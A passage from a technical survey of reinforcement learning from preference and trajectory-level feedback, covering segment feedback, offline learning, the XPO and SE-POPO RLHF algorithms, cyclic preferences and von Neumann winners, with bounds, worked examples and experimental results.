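2. One of them, v, is the secret. The agent knows the list but not which vector is v.
3. In the first step, the agent picks a vector a from the list and moves to a state labelled a. The reward is (1 + a·v + max(0, a·v − 2/3))/3.
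4. In the second step, its action makes no difference. The reward is (1 − a·v)/3.

When the agent adds the two rewards, the a·v terms cancel. The total is 2/3 for every wrong vector and 7/9 for v. The table shows this for seven evenly spaced vectors in a plane.

| Angle between a and v | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |
| 51° | 0.541 | 0.126 | 0.667 |
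| 103° | 0.259 | 0.408 | 0.667 |
| 154° | 0.033 | 0.634 | 0.667 |

An agent that sees both rewards learns from each wrong choice how far that choice is from v. The second reward is linear in v, so d noiseless observations in independent directions would determine v, and order d²/ε² episodes are enough with noise. For d = 200 and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 4 million. If the agent sees only the total, it learns from a wrong choice only that the chosen vector is not v, so it has to search the list, which takes order N episodes.

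Each of the two reward functions is easy to learn separately, because it changes at a rate of at least 1/3 as a·v changes, but their sum is constant until a·v exceeds 2/3. The result therefore does not apply when each step's reward is linear in known features, since the total is then linear in the same unknown weights. It is consistent with the coverability bound, because the agent can reach N different states by N different first actions, so C is at least N and the upper bound is exponential too.

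### Which of the two losses is expensive

In the same problem, replacing numbers with comparisons increases the amount of feedback needed by a constant factor, while replacing feedback on steps with feedback on episodes increases it by a factor exponential in d. If the judge compares whole trajectories, any two wrong choices have equal hidden reward, so the answer is a coin flip unless one of the trajectories used v. The agent again has to search the list. If the judge compares only the second steps, the difference in reward is linear in v and never exceeds 2/3, so κ is below 4.5, and order d²/ε² comparisons are enough.

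This agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem but limits their conclusion that preferences add little difficulty. Preferences add little compared with total rewards, which can themselves be far less informative than rewards at every step. P2R needs as many episodes as its base algorithm, and here every base algorithm that learns from totals needs exponentially many. P2R can need just as many comparisons, because the eluder dimension of the possible total rewards is of order N. The dimension is this large because trying one wrong vector gives almost no information about the others.

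In this problem, the agent sees the trajectory that produced each total. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026), the agent sees the total reward of an episode but not the states it passed through. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the agent does not see the states, regret exponential in H is unavoidable in the worst case.

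### Feedback on parts of an episode

A judge could also assess an episode in parts, for example by judging a drive one intersection at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides an episode of H steps into m equal segments and gives the agent one signal per segment, so the agent gets one signal per episode when m = 1 and one per step when m = H. Each state-action pair has a hidden reward between −r and r. T here counts single episodes.

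In one version, the signal is a binary label, which is positive with probability σ(segment reward) for the logistic σ. The agent still maximises the hidden reward, not the chance of a positive label, so it can use ordinary planning. It fits the rewards by maximum likelihood, adds random noise to them and plays the best policy for the result. The regret bound contains the factor exp(Hr/2m). For H = 100 and r = 0.5, this gives:

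| Segments | Factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 148 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 |

Du and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponential factor for large T, so a better algorithm cannot remove that factor. The lower bound also contains √m. Once a segment's total reward is at most about 1 or 2, dividing it further no longer lowers the bound, because the labels become close to coin flips.

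The exponential part of this lower bound does not apply to comparisons. In the hard case used to prove it, the best action leads to a reward of r at every step and the other actions lead to slightly less, so nearly every label is positive and the labels barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. A comparison of two such trajectories would depend on the difference between their rewards, which would be near zero, where the logistic curve is steepest.

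In the other version, the signal is the sum of the segment's rewards plus noise. With known transitions, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound of order SA√(HT) and a lower bound of order √(SAHT). Apart from logarithms, neither depends on m. If the noise in each step has variance 1, the noise in the episode's total has variance H, and adding the m segment sums gives the same total with the same noise. The agent learns more about individual steps from the segment sums, but regret depends only on the expected total. The two bounds differ by a factor of √(SA), so they do not rule out a gain of that size from finer feedback. For m = 1, the upper bound improves on that of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of √H, because the agent first explores to cover every direction of the reward vector.

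The experiments used H = 100, r = 0.5 and 20 runs for each of nine values of m. With binary labels, 9 states and 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as m grew, including a steep drop between m = 1 and m = 20. Regret could not follow the exponential factor over the full range of m because each episode can add at most 100. With sums, regret stayed almost constant for small m and fell slightly for large m. That test had only 3 states and 1,000 episodes because the algorithms for sums need a lot of computation.

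Liu and colleagues find the same pattern in linear MDPs. With known transitions, the optimal regret for sums is of order d√(HT) for any m, and here the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithms. They also let the agent choose where to cut each episode. For binary labels, their bound contains the sum of 1/σ′(length × r) over the segments, and the longest segments contribute most of this sum. With r = 0.5, the sum is about 1,500 for ten segments of 10 steps, and about 9,100 for five segments of 5 steps and five of 15. Equal segments are therefore best under this analysis, and cutting according to the features of the trajectory changes only logarithmic factors.

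### Learning from recorded episodes

An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset and does not explore, so offline results show how much of the difficulty remains without exploration. These results depend on a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that a target policy reaches a state-action pair and the probability of that pair in the data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that if this coefficient is small, learning from each episode's total reward is harder than learning from per-step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in H.

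This was not obvious, because the data may contain no complete trajectory of the target policy. Suppose an episode has 20 steps, with one state and two actions at each step, and the data come from random actions. A given sequence of actions appears once in about a million episodes, but each single action appears in half of them, so the coefficient is only 2. The agent can then recover the reward of each action by regression on the episodes' total rewards.

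Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine more precisely how much extra data is needed when feedback comes only at the end of an episode. Their pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, evaluates its current policy with a reward function and a Q-function that fit the data but give that policy a low value, then shifts towards actions with higher Q-values. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the number of trajectories it needs is of order H⁴/ε² times the coverage coefficient of the best policy. They prove that order H⁴/ε² is unavoidable, whereas the known lower bound with per-step rewards is of order H³/ε².

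Their lower bound uses a chain like the one above, with no transitions to learn and a coefficient of at most 2, so neither exploration nor poor coverage explains the extra factor of H. That factor probably comes from noise in the total. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and H with the right average, so its standard deviation can be of order H. In Du and colleagues' model the standard deviation is only √H, which is why they find no such loss. On this chain the gap is wider than a factor of H, because an agent with per-step rewards could estimate each step separately and would need only order H²/ε² trajectories.

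For comparisons, OPAC again replaces the squared error with the logistic loss, and the leading dependence on H and coverage stays the same. Extra constants depend on the link function over reward differences as large as H, where the logistic curve can be almost flat.

The problem with the secret vector takes exponentially many episodes because the learner has to explore. If a dataset covers all N vectors equally, the coverage coefficient of the best policy is N, and the offline bound is also exponential. If the coefficient is 2, whoever collected the data has already done the search, since half of the recorded episodes use v.

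Good coverage is not always enough when the goal is something other than a sum of rewards. Suppose an episode succeeds only if all H steps succeed, and the agent wants to maximise the chance of success. In a chain with one correct action per step, random data contain each correct action half the time, but an episode succeeds with probability 2^(−H). A judge comparing two failed episodes by outcome would have no reason to prefer either. Ren and Xie prove that an offline agent may need order 2^H trajectories here, even with a coverage coefficient of at most 2.

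## Large reward ranges: XPO and SE-POPO

In the problem with the secret vector, comparisons of second steps worked well because the rewards never differed by more than 2/3. Wider ranges make most of the bounds in this field much larger. If every trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and R, two trajectories can differ by up to R, and the logistic link gives

κ = 1/σ′(R) = 2 + e^R + e^(−R)

This is about 5 for R = 1, 150 for R = 5 and 22,000 for R = 10.

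κ grows so quickly because, when one trajectory almost always wins, further wins reveal little about the size of the gap. A trajectory that is better by 5 loses about one comparison in 150, and one that is better by 10 loses about one in 22,000. After 100 wins in a row, an agent still cannot tell which of these gaps it is facing. Measuring a difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2.2 million comparisons.

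The agent often does not need to measure such a gap. Suppose three trajectories are worth 0, 9 and 10. If the agent compares each of the better two with the worst, they win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and it needs about 110,000 comparisons of each before the difference between these win rates exceeds two standard errors. If it compares the better two with each other, the one worth 10 wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough. Whether the agent needs exponentially many comparisons therefore depends on which trajectories it compares, and on whether it has to know the size of a gap or only which trajectory is better.

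### Staying close to a reference policy

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Transitions are deterministic because each action adds its token to the text. A trajectory is a complete response. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies all environments with a random starting state and deterministic transitions, including ones where the agent does not know the transitions.

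Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers written by people. The agent then maximises

J(π) = E[r(τ)] − β · E[log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))]

The second expectation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and reference policies, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. The policy that maximises J gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β). Suppose π_ref gives a response with reward 0 a probability of 99% and a response with reward 1 a probability of 1%. The best policy then chooses the better response only 2.7% of the time when β = 1, but 99.6% of the time when β = 0.1.

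Taking logarithms gives a link between the best policy π⋆ and its value:

β log(π⋆(τ)/π_ref(τ)) = r(τ) − V⋆(s₁)

Here V⋆(s₁) is the highest regularized value that any policy can achieve from the prompt s₁. It is the same for every response to that prompt, so it cancels when the judge compares two of them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used training method, relies on this cancellation. It treats β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) as the reward and fits the policy to the judge's answers by maximum likelihood, without a separate reward model.

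### XPO

Online DPO repeatedly draws two responses from the current policy, asks the judge to compare them and refits the policy. It explores only through the randomness of that policy. Xie and colleagues prove that this exploration can fail even with two possible responses. If π_ref rarely produces the better one, then with constant probability every policy in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds.

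Their algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), adds one term to the DPO objective. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one response from its current policy and another, τ̃, from π_ref.
2. It asks the judge to compare them.
3. It chooses the policy that minimises the DPO loss on all comparisons so far plus α Σ log π(τ̃), summed over all the responses drawn from π_ref.

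The added term lowers the probability of responses the reference policy already produces. It is also a form of optimism because, by the link above, a low log π(τ̃) corresponds to a reward function under which the best achievable value is far above the reward of τ̃. XPO therefore favours policies that predict a large advantage over the reference policy, much as P-OMLE maximises the predicted advantage over a reference trajectory. Unlike PbOP, XPO needs no search over confidence sets. Its objective is non-convex but differentiable, so standard training software can handle it.

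Theorem 3.1 implies that XPO finds an ε-optimal policy, measured by J, after a number of rounds of order

(V + R)² · e^(4R) · C log N/ε²

up to logarithms. N is the number of candidate policies and V bounds the size of β log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)), which Xie and colleagues expect to be about R. C is the coverability of whole trajectories rather than of single state-action pairs. For language models the two coincide, because the state contains all the earlier tokens. In other environments they can differ greatly. In the earlier chain of 20 steps with two actions each, the coverability of trajectories is about a million if the agent considers every policy, compared with 2 for state-action pairs.

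The bound's advantage over online DPO is that it has no factor of exp(1/β). But its factor of e^(4R) is 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees have it. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, they conjectured that it might be unavoidable.

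Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using three large batches of comparisons. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 29.4 and DPO without the exploration term scored 27.3. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They warn that retraining with a different random seed can change these scores by 3 to 4 points, so the differences may be due to chance.

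### The choice of comparison policy

XPO draws its second response from π_ref in every round. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove that this choice can cause an exponential delay. Their example has three responses, worth 0, R − 2 and R, and a reference policy that produces each of the two good ones with probability 1/M. The agent mostly compares good responses with the poor one, and the good ones win every time, so it treats them as equally valuable. If β is at most 1 and M is at most exp(R/β), then with probability at least 1/64 the agent's policy stays at least 0.01 below the best for min(M, e^R/2) rounds. For R = 10 and a large M, that is about 11,000 rounds. This delay is much shorter than XPO's bound allows, but it shows that the exponential factor is not just a weakness of the proof.

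Drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail. Li and Yan show this for VPO, an algorithm similar to XPO that measures its optimism against a fixed policy. In their example, one response has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. VPO may become optimistic about the two zero-reward responses and keep comparing them with each other, which gives no information about the third. With probability at least 16%, this lasts for exp(R/β)/2 rounds.

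Li and Yan therefore compare each new policy with the previous one, as PbTS and RPO do, and also measure optimism against the previous policy. As the agent improves, so does the policy it compares itself with. For A possible responses to a single prompt and β = 0, their regret bound is of order

(A^(3/2)R^(3/2) + A²R)√T

up to logarithms. With A = R = 10, this is 2,000√T. For β > 0, the regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). They conjecture that regularization makes a rate slower than √T unavoidable if a bound is to have no exponential factors. For small β the difference is slight: the exponent is 0.505 at β = 0.02. Their analysis does not cover more than one prompt.

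### SE-POPO: improving in stages

SE-POPO handles random prompts by first learning to win comparisons against a fixed policy, called the sampler, and then replacing the sampler with a better one.

POPO, the subroutine for the first part, draws one response from the current policy and one from the sampler. Like XPO, it adds an exploration bonus to the DPO objective, but its bonus is the predicted probability of beating the sampler instead of a predicted reward. POPO is designed to keep preference regret low, which here means the best policy's win rate against the sampler minus the agent's, summed over the rounds.

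Theorem 4.4 assumes that win probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, POPO's preference regret after T rounds is at most of order

√(dT log(T/d) log(N/δ)) + βTD

where N is now the number of candidate reward functions and D is the divergence of the best policy from π_ref. The reward range does not appear, because the agent never converts a probability into a reward.

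The second part needs this conversion. Suppose that the best response is worth r⋆, the agent's response r and the sampler's r′. Lemma 4.1 states that if r − r′ is at most 1, then

r⋆ − r ≤ 20R · [σ(r⋆ − r′) − σ(r − r′)]

The agent's response then wins at most 73% of the time against the sampler's. If the best response wins more than 80% of the time, the bracket is at least 0.05, and the loss in reward cannot exceed R. If the best response wins less often, the reward differences lie on the steep part of the logistic curve, unless the agent's response wins so rarely that the bracket is again at least 0.05. The lemma does not apply when the sampler's response is worth 0, the agent's is worth 9 and the best is worth 10. The win rates of the agent's response and the best response then differ by only 0.00008, although the loss is 1.

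SE-POPO makes the sampler good enough for the lemma as follows:

1. It starts with π_ref as the sampler.
2. It runs POPO for T rounds.
3. It makes a random mixture of the policies from those rounds the new sampler.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has run POPO ⌈R⌉ times, and returns the last mixture.

Comparisons with a poor sampler can still lead to a better one. If the sampler's responses have reward 0 and the best responses have reward 10, a policy with low preference regret must beat the sampler in almost every comparison. A response that wins 95% of the time has a reward 2.9 higher than the sampler's. The proof relies on a gain of only 1 per stage, so after about R stages the sampler is within 1 of the best reward for most prompts. The lemma then converts preference regret into reward regret in the last stage.

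Each stage can fail on a share of prompts of order R√(d log(N/δ)/T). Over R stages this adds up to R² times the square root, and each failure can cost up to R, so the final error is of order R³√(d log(N/δ)/T). Solving for T and multiplying by the number of stages gives Theorem 4.5. If β shrinks faster than 1/√T and D is bounded, SE-POPO finds an ε-optimal policy with a number of comparisons of order

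dR⁷ log(N/δ)/ε²

up to logarithms. The table compares the factors that depend on the range, leaving out XPO's polynomial one.

| R | κ | XPO: e^(4R) | SE-POPO: R⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 55 | 1 |
| 5 | 150 | 490 million | 78,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 10 million |
| 20 | 490 million | 6 × 10³⁴ | 1.3 billion |

The result disproves the conjecture for this setting, but with d = 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula still gives 10 billion comparisons before constants and logarithms. The guarantee also covers only the final policy, and during the early stages the sampler's responses may be worth almost R less than the best ones.

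The assumption that win probabilities are linear may hide some of the dependence on R. With finitely many prompts and responses, the assumption holds with one feature per prompt and pair of responses, and the number of features does not depend on R. But if rewards are linear in a few features, the logistic link makes the win probabilities nonlinear in them. An appendix handles such cases by replacing d with a more general measure of complexity. For this class, the usual bound on a related measure, the eluder dimension, contains κ², so the exponential factor could return.

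### Tests on language models

The experiments used a simplified bonus because the original requires new responses from the model at every training step. Lemma 4.7 shows that the two bonuses differ by an amount proportional to β. The implementation also departs from the theory by drawing both responses from the current policy and updating π_ref to the newest policy after each of three iterations. A reward model replaced human judges.

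| After three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training (%) | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts (%) | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 score, different judge | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SE-POPO leads throughout, but its margins over XPO are smaller than the variation that Xie and colleagues saw between training runs. The experimenters also tuned the strength of the exploration bonus on AlpacaEval, which gives XPO and SE-POPO an advantage over DPO on that benchmark.

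A separate test of samplers supports the theory more directly. With DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy raised the average reward from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third iterations, while drawing one of them from the initial model raised it only from −4.09 to −2.63. (The published table appears to swap −0.02 and −2.63, judging from the accompanying text and the main results.) Yet the final win rates against the initial model were close, at 91% and 89% respectively. Win rate barely reflects further improvement once a policy beats a weak opponent most of the time.

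### Using past comparisons to direct exploration

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty to POPO's bonus. Its algorithm, DEPO, represents each response by the average of the model's internal activations, reduced to 512 numbers. For two responses whose features differ by x, DEPO raises the predicted reward difference by a multiple of √(xᵀM⁻¹x) before computing the win probability. As in the linear algorithms, M records the directions that earlier comparisons have covered.

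Their Theorem 1 bounds preference regret by order

√T log(N/δ) + e^(O(W))·d√T

up to logarithms, where W bounds the length of the reward weights. The reward range therefore enters exponentially again. They describe their contribution as separate from SE-POPO's and aim to reduce the dependence on dimension. If the average of xxᵀ is at least γ in every direction in every round, √d(√(T/γ) + 1/γ²) replaces d√T.

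However, the theorem also assumes that x has length at most 1. The average squared components of x along d perpendicular directions then add up to at most 1, so γ cannot exceed 1/d. Therefore √(dT/γ) is at least d√T, and the new bound is never smaller than the general one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The experimental results are more favourable. In the same three-iteration setup, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, while POPO scored 40.1. DEPO's comparisons also covered the feature space more evenly. In a programming test where the judge preferred the program that passed more test cases, DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems and POPO solved 58.2%. The uncertainty bonus may not have caused these gains. The implemented version adds the bonus only to recorded pairs, where the uncertainty does not depend on the policy. The bonus can change how strongly a pair affects training, but it does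 not directly reward unfamiliar responses.

### Why random transitions are harder

XPO's link between policy and reward fails when transitions are random. In the lottery example, winning and losing trajectories contain the same action, so π(τ)/π_ref(τ) is the same for both, and DPO assigns them the same reward. DPO can fit only the lottery's overall win rate of 36%, so it ranks the constant policy higher. Xie and colleagues believe that DPO's objective is unsuitable for random transitions without changes.

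SE-POPO has the same problem. Its proof needs a policy that produces the best response to every prompt, since that policy also has the highest win rate against any sampler. With random transitions, such a policy may not exist, as the lottery shows.

Some problems require exponentially many comparisons whatever the algorithm. Suppose a safe action leads to a middle state worth 0, and a gamble leads with equal probability to a bottom state worth −9.5 or a top state worth either 9 or 10. The gamble is worth −0.25 if the top state is worth 9 and +0.25 if it is worth 10. To choose the better action, an agent has to distinguish these cases, even if it knows the transitions and the other two rewards. The middle state beats the top one about once in 8,100 comparisons in the first case and once in 22,000 in the second. Comparisons between the top and bottom states are even less informative, so the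 agent needs tens of thousands of comparisons. Raising both possible values of the top state by 1 and lowering the bottom state by 1 multiplies that number by about 2.7, while the two actions still differ by only 0.25.

SE-POPO does not need this many comparisons because it only has to find better responses, whereas here the agent has to measure a large gap with no outcomes in between. If the environment also had outcomes worth 1, 2, ..., 9, the agent could measure ten small gaps and add them up. Measuring a difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.32 takes about 5,100 comparisons this way and about 220,000 directly.

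## Judges without one fixed reward

Measuring a large gap in hidden reward can take a huge number of comparisons, but the agent can still assume that the gap exists and stays the same. That assumption fails when a person's preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A), when they change while the agent is learning, or when several judges disagree. Guarantees are still possible in these cases, but they are weaker or apply to something other than expected reward.

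### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose a household robot has three cleaning routines, called rock, paper and scissors, and each always produces the same trajectory. The judge prefers paper to rock in 75% of comparisons, rock to scissors in 65%, and scissors to paper in 60%. A person who favours whichever routine is better on two of three criteria, such as speed, quietness and tidiness, can have cyclic preferences like these. No hidden reward explains them, because each routine would need a higher reward than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle. Wang and colleagues point to experiments in which people's preferences formed cycles.

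Every routine loses to one of the others, but the robot can pick a routine at random at the start of each episode. The table shows how often each routine beats each opponent, and how often the robot wins if it plays paper with probability 0.3, rock with 0.2 and scissors with 0.5.

| Opponent | Paper wins | Rock wins | Scissors wins | Mixture wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 50% | 25% | 60% | 50% |
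| Rock | 75% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Scissors | 40% | 65% | 50% | 50% |

No routine beats this mixture more than half the time, so no other mixture does either, since another mixture's win rate against it is an average of the win rates of its routines. This mixture is therefore a von Neumann winner.

With finitely many states, actions and steps, a von Neumann winner always exists. Suppose two players each choose a policy, possibly at random, to maximise their own win rate against the other. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. By the minimax theorem, v is also the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first. The game is symmetric, so the highest win rate that the second player can guarantee is also v, and the lowest to which it can hold the first is therefore 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, so v is one half, and any policy that guarantees this win rate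 is a von Neumann winner.

Wang and colleagues measure how close a policy is to optimal by its duality gap, which is twice the amount by which its strongest opponent's win rate exceeds one half. Playing only scissors has a gap of 0.3, since rock beats it 65% of the time. Playing all three routines equally often has a gap of 0.1, since paper beats that mixture 55% of the time.

A von Neumann winner does not, in general, come with a guarantee about expected reward. If a hidden reward exists and transitions are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest expected reward, but with random transitions it may not be.

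PbOP's analysis assumes there is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Wang and colleagues observe that such a policy always exists, even when preferences are cyclic, because it may be randomized. But low preference regret is a weaker guarantee when preferences are cyclic. The mixture in the table beats rock exactly half the time, so an agent that plays rock in every episode has zero preference regret, although paper would beat it 75% of the time. A small duality gap ensures that no policy beats the agent's policy much more than half the time.

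### A game between two copies of the environment

Wang and colleagues find a von Neumann winner by giving each of two players its own copy of the environment. The players act separately, and the judge then compares their trajectories. Each player's payoff is the probability that its trajectory wins. This setup is a Markov game, the multi-player version of a Markov decision process.

Each player must see only its own copy of the environment. Otherwise, a player could watch the other begin the rock routine and respond with paper, which no policy in the original environment can do. In a Nash equilibrium under this restriction, where neither player can gain by changing its policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

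The game is easiest to solve when the judge looks only at the final state, for example at how clean the kitchen is at the end. The value of a final state to one player still depends on where the other player tends to finish, and this changes as the other player learns. Algorithms for adversarial Markov decision processes can cope with such changes. They assume fixed transitions but allow an adversary to choose new rewards in every episode, and they bound the regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight. Wang and colleagues use two of these learners:

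1. Each learner chooses a policy and runs it for one episode.
2. The judge compares the two final states.
3. The winning learner receives a reward of 1 at its last step, and the other receives 0. All earlier rewards are 0.
4. After T rounds, the agent returns a uniform mixture of the first learner's policies.

This extends Sparring to problems with several steps. Ailon and colleagues had no bound for Sparring, but a regret bound for adversarial rewards holds even when the opponent keeps changing.

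Suppose each learner has regret of at most b√T over T rounds. The first learner's average win rate is then at most b/√T below the win rate of the best fixed policy against the second learner's mixture, and the same holds for the second learner against the first. The two learners' average win rates add to 1, so adding the two inequalities shows that the mixtures have a duality gap of at most 2b/√T. Playing the first mixture against itself at most doubles the gap, so 16b²/ε² rounds are enough for a gap of ε.

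With an existing algorithm for finite states and actions, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² rounds, each with one comparison. For S = 10, A = 2, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 2.5 million rounds. For linear MDPs, the algorithm's regret grows as T^(6/7) and the bound becomes d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, or about 6 × 10²³ rounds for d = 10 and the same H and ε. Both versions run in polynomial time, and any adversarial learner with lower regret would improve the bounds.

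The final mixture can contain millions of policies. For finite states and actions, the agent can replace it with a single policy by running the mixture for more episodes and recording how often it takes each action in each state at each step. A policy with the same frequencies reaches the final states with nearly the same probabilities, and nothing else matters to this judge. (The published lemma asks for order SA/ε² extra episodes, but its proof needs H² times as many.)

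### When the whole trajectory matters

If the judge also cares how the robot cleaned the kitchen, the players may need to remember what they have done. For this case, Wang and colleagues adapt OMLE, the maximum-likelihood method they also used for hidden rewards. Besides the plausible transition models, the agent now keeps a set of plausible preference functions. In each round, it does the following:

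1. It chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate under any plausible model.
2. It chooses the opponent that would beat this policy most often under any plausible model.
3. It runs both policies, asks the judge to compare the trajectories, and discards the models that no longer fit.

At the end, it returns a mixture of the policies from step 1. The method works because the first step overestimates the policy's guaranteed win rate and the second underestimates it. If the two estimates are far apart, the plausible models disagree about the transitions or the comparison the agent will request next, so the new data will rule some of them out. If the estimates are close, the policy is already nearly unbeatable.

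When the chosen policies explore enough on their own, the number of rounds is of order

(d_P log N_P + d_M log N_M)/ε²

where d_P and N_P are the eluder dimension and size of the class of transition models, and d_M and N_M are those of the class of preference functions. As in POPO's bound, the factor κ does not appear.

But the class of preference functions must be small. The earlier chain of 20 steps with two actions per step has about a million trajectories, which form about 550 billion pairs. If the judge's answer on each pair could be unrelated to all the others, d_M would be about 550 billion. Wang and colleagues claim computational efficiency only for the method based on final states. They leave open whether an ordinary single-player algorithm could find a von Neumann winner.

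### Cycles in a single step

For one-step problems, *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) obtains much slower growth in regret. It assumes the judge prefers a response with features φ₁ to one with features φ₂ with probability σ(φ₁ᵀΘφ₂). The unknown matrix Θ satisfies Θᵀ = −Θ, so swapping the responses changes the sign of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂. This model can represent cycles. For example, with one feature for each cleaning routine and a logistic link σ, the entries of Θ for paper over rock, rock over scissors and scissors over paper are 1.10, 0.62 and 0.41.

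They also subtract a penalty from each player's payoff, for example for moving away from a reference policy. The agent draws one response from the equilibrium for its current estimate of Θ and the other from a fixed exploration policy. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the regret of the equilibrium policies, up to constants and factors that depend on the link, by the smaller of

ηd⁴ log²(T/d)/C and d²√(T/C) log(T/d)

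where 1/η is the strength of the penalty. C measures how well the exploration policy covers all feature directions and is at most 1/d.

The first bound grows slowly because the penalty is strongly convex. With the penalty, an error of size e in the estimate causes a loss of only order e², whereas without it the loss can be of order e. Errors fall roughly as 1/√t, so the loss in round t falls as 1/t, and the total grows only as a power of log T. With d = 10, C = 0.1 and η = 1, the first bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 20 million rounds.

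To get this rate, the agent learns the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, which may differ from the von Neumann winner, and the regret leaves out the exploratory response, which may be poor in every round.

### Preferences that change between episodes

The methods for cyclic preferences assume constant win probabilities. Tsuchiya and colleagues study a recommendation problem where these probabilities can change between episodes, as long as the changes don't depend on what the agent does. The loss from showing a pair of items is one minus the average of their Borda scores.

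Borda scores exist for any preferences, including cycles, but they can favour an item that loses to another. If rock, paper and scissors are the items at some state, and the random opponent can be any of the three, paper has the highest score:

- Paper: (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.40)/3 = 0.55
- Scissors: (0.60 + 0.35 + 0.50)/3 = 0.48
- Rock: (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.65)/3 = 0.47

An agent that minimises this loss shows paper, although scissors beats paper 60% of the time. The scores also depend on which other items are available. Adding two more copies of scissors raises rock's score to 0.54 and lowers paper's to 0.49, so rock becomes the best item. A von Neumann winner would keep the same probabilities for rock and paper and split the probability of scissors among the copies. Wang and colleagues note that it is the only solution concept satisfying two consistency conditions from social choice theory, one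 of which concerns such copies.

The agent never observes a Borda score, but one comparison of a random pair gives an estimate for all A items at a state. If the left item loses, the agent estimates that item's loss as A and every other item's loss as 0. These estimates are correct on average because each item appears on the left with probability 1/A, but they are very noisy. They are even noisier at states the agent rarely visits, because it must also divide by the small probability of a visit.

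The first algorithm of Tsuchiya and colleagues solves this problem by planning with visit probabilities. In each episode, it chooses the probability of visiting each state and showing each pair there, so that the estimated loss over past episodes is low and the probabilities don't change too abruptly. It considers only policies that show a random pair with probability at least ρ at every state. A rarely visited state has noisy estimates, but it also contributes little to the total loss, and in the proof these two effects cancel. The regret is then at most of order

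H log(SA)/η + ηSAT/ρ + ρH²T

where η now controls how quickly the policy changes. Here T counts episodes, each with H comparisons, and S counts the states across all steps.

With the best η and ρ, this gives the optimal rate of (H³SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For H = 5, S = 10, A = 10 and a million episodes, ρ is about 0.9% and the bound is about 232,000. That averages 0.23 per episode, out of a maximum of 5.

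This algorithm solves an optimisation problem over all states in every episode. The second algorithm keeps a separate distribution over pairs at each state and updates it with a simple formula. It lowers the probability of pairs with a high estimated loss from that state to the end of the episode, and gives a bonus to pairs that lead to rarely visited states. It ran faster in small experiments, but its bound is larger by a factor of H^(1/3)A^(2/3), about 8 in the example.

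The hard case behind the lower bound explains this rate. The good items beat one another equally often, and the best one differs only in how often it beats bad items, so the agent must show bad items to find it. If the best item is better by g, identifying it at one state takes order A/g² comparisons with bad items, each of which adds regret of order H. An agent that doesn't identify it loses g on each of n visits. The two losses are equal when g = (HA/n)^(1/3), and each is then of order (HA)^(1/3)n^(2/3). A typical state receives n = TH/S visits, so summing over the S states gives the upper bound without its logarithm.

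When the agent also has to learn the transitions, the first algorithm's bound gains two terms, HSA√T and HS⁴A². Both grow more slowly than T^(2/3), but in the example each is larger than the main term until T reaches about 100 million.

The user also loses any guarantee that the agent will keep up with the changes, because regret compares it with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Suppose one item scores 0.8 in the first half of learning and 0.2 in the second, and another does the reverse. Each averages 0.5, so an agent can have zero regret without switching to whichever item is currently better. Tsuchiya and colleagues leave open the problem of adversarial comparisons of whole trajectories.

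### Several imperfect judges

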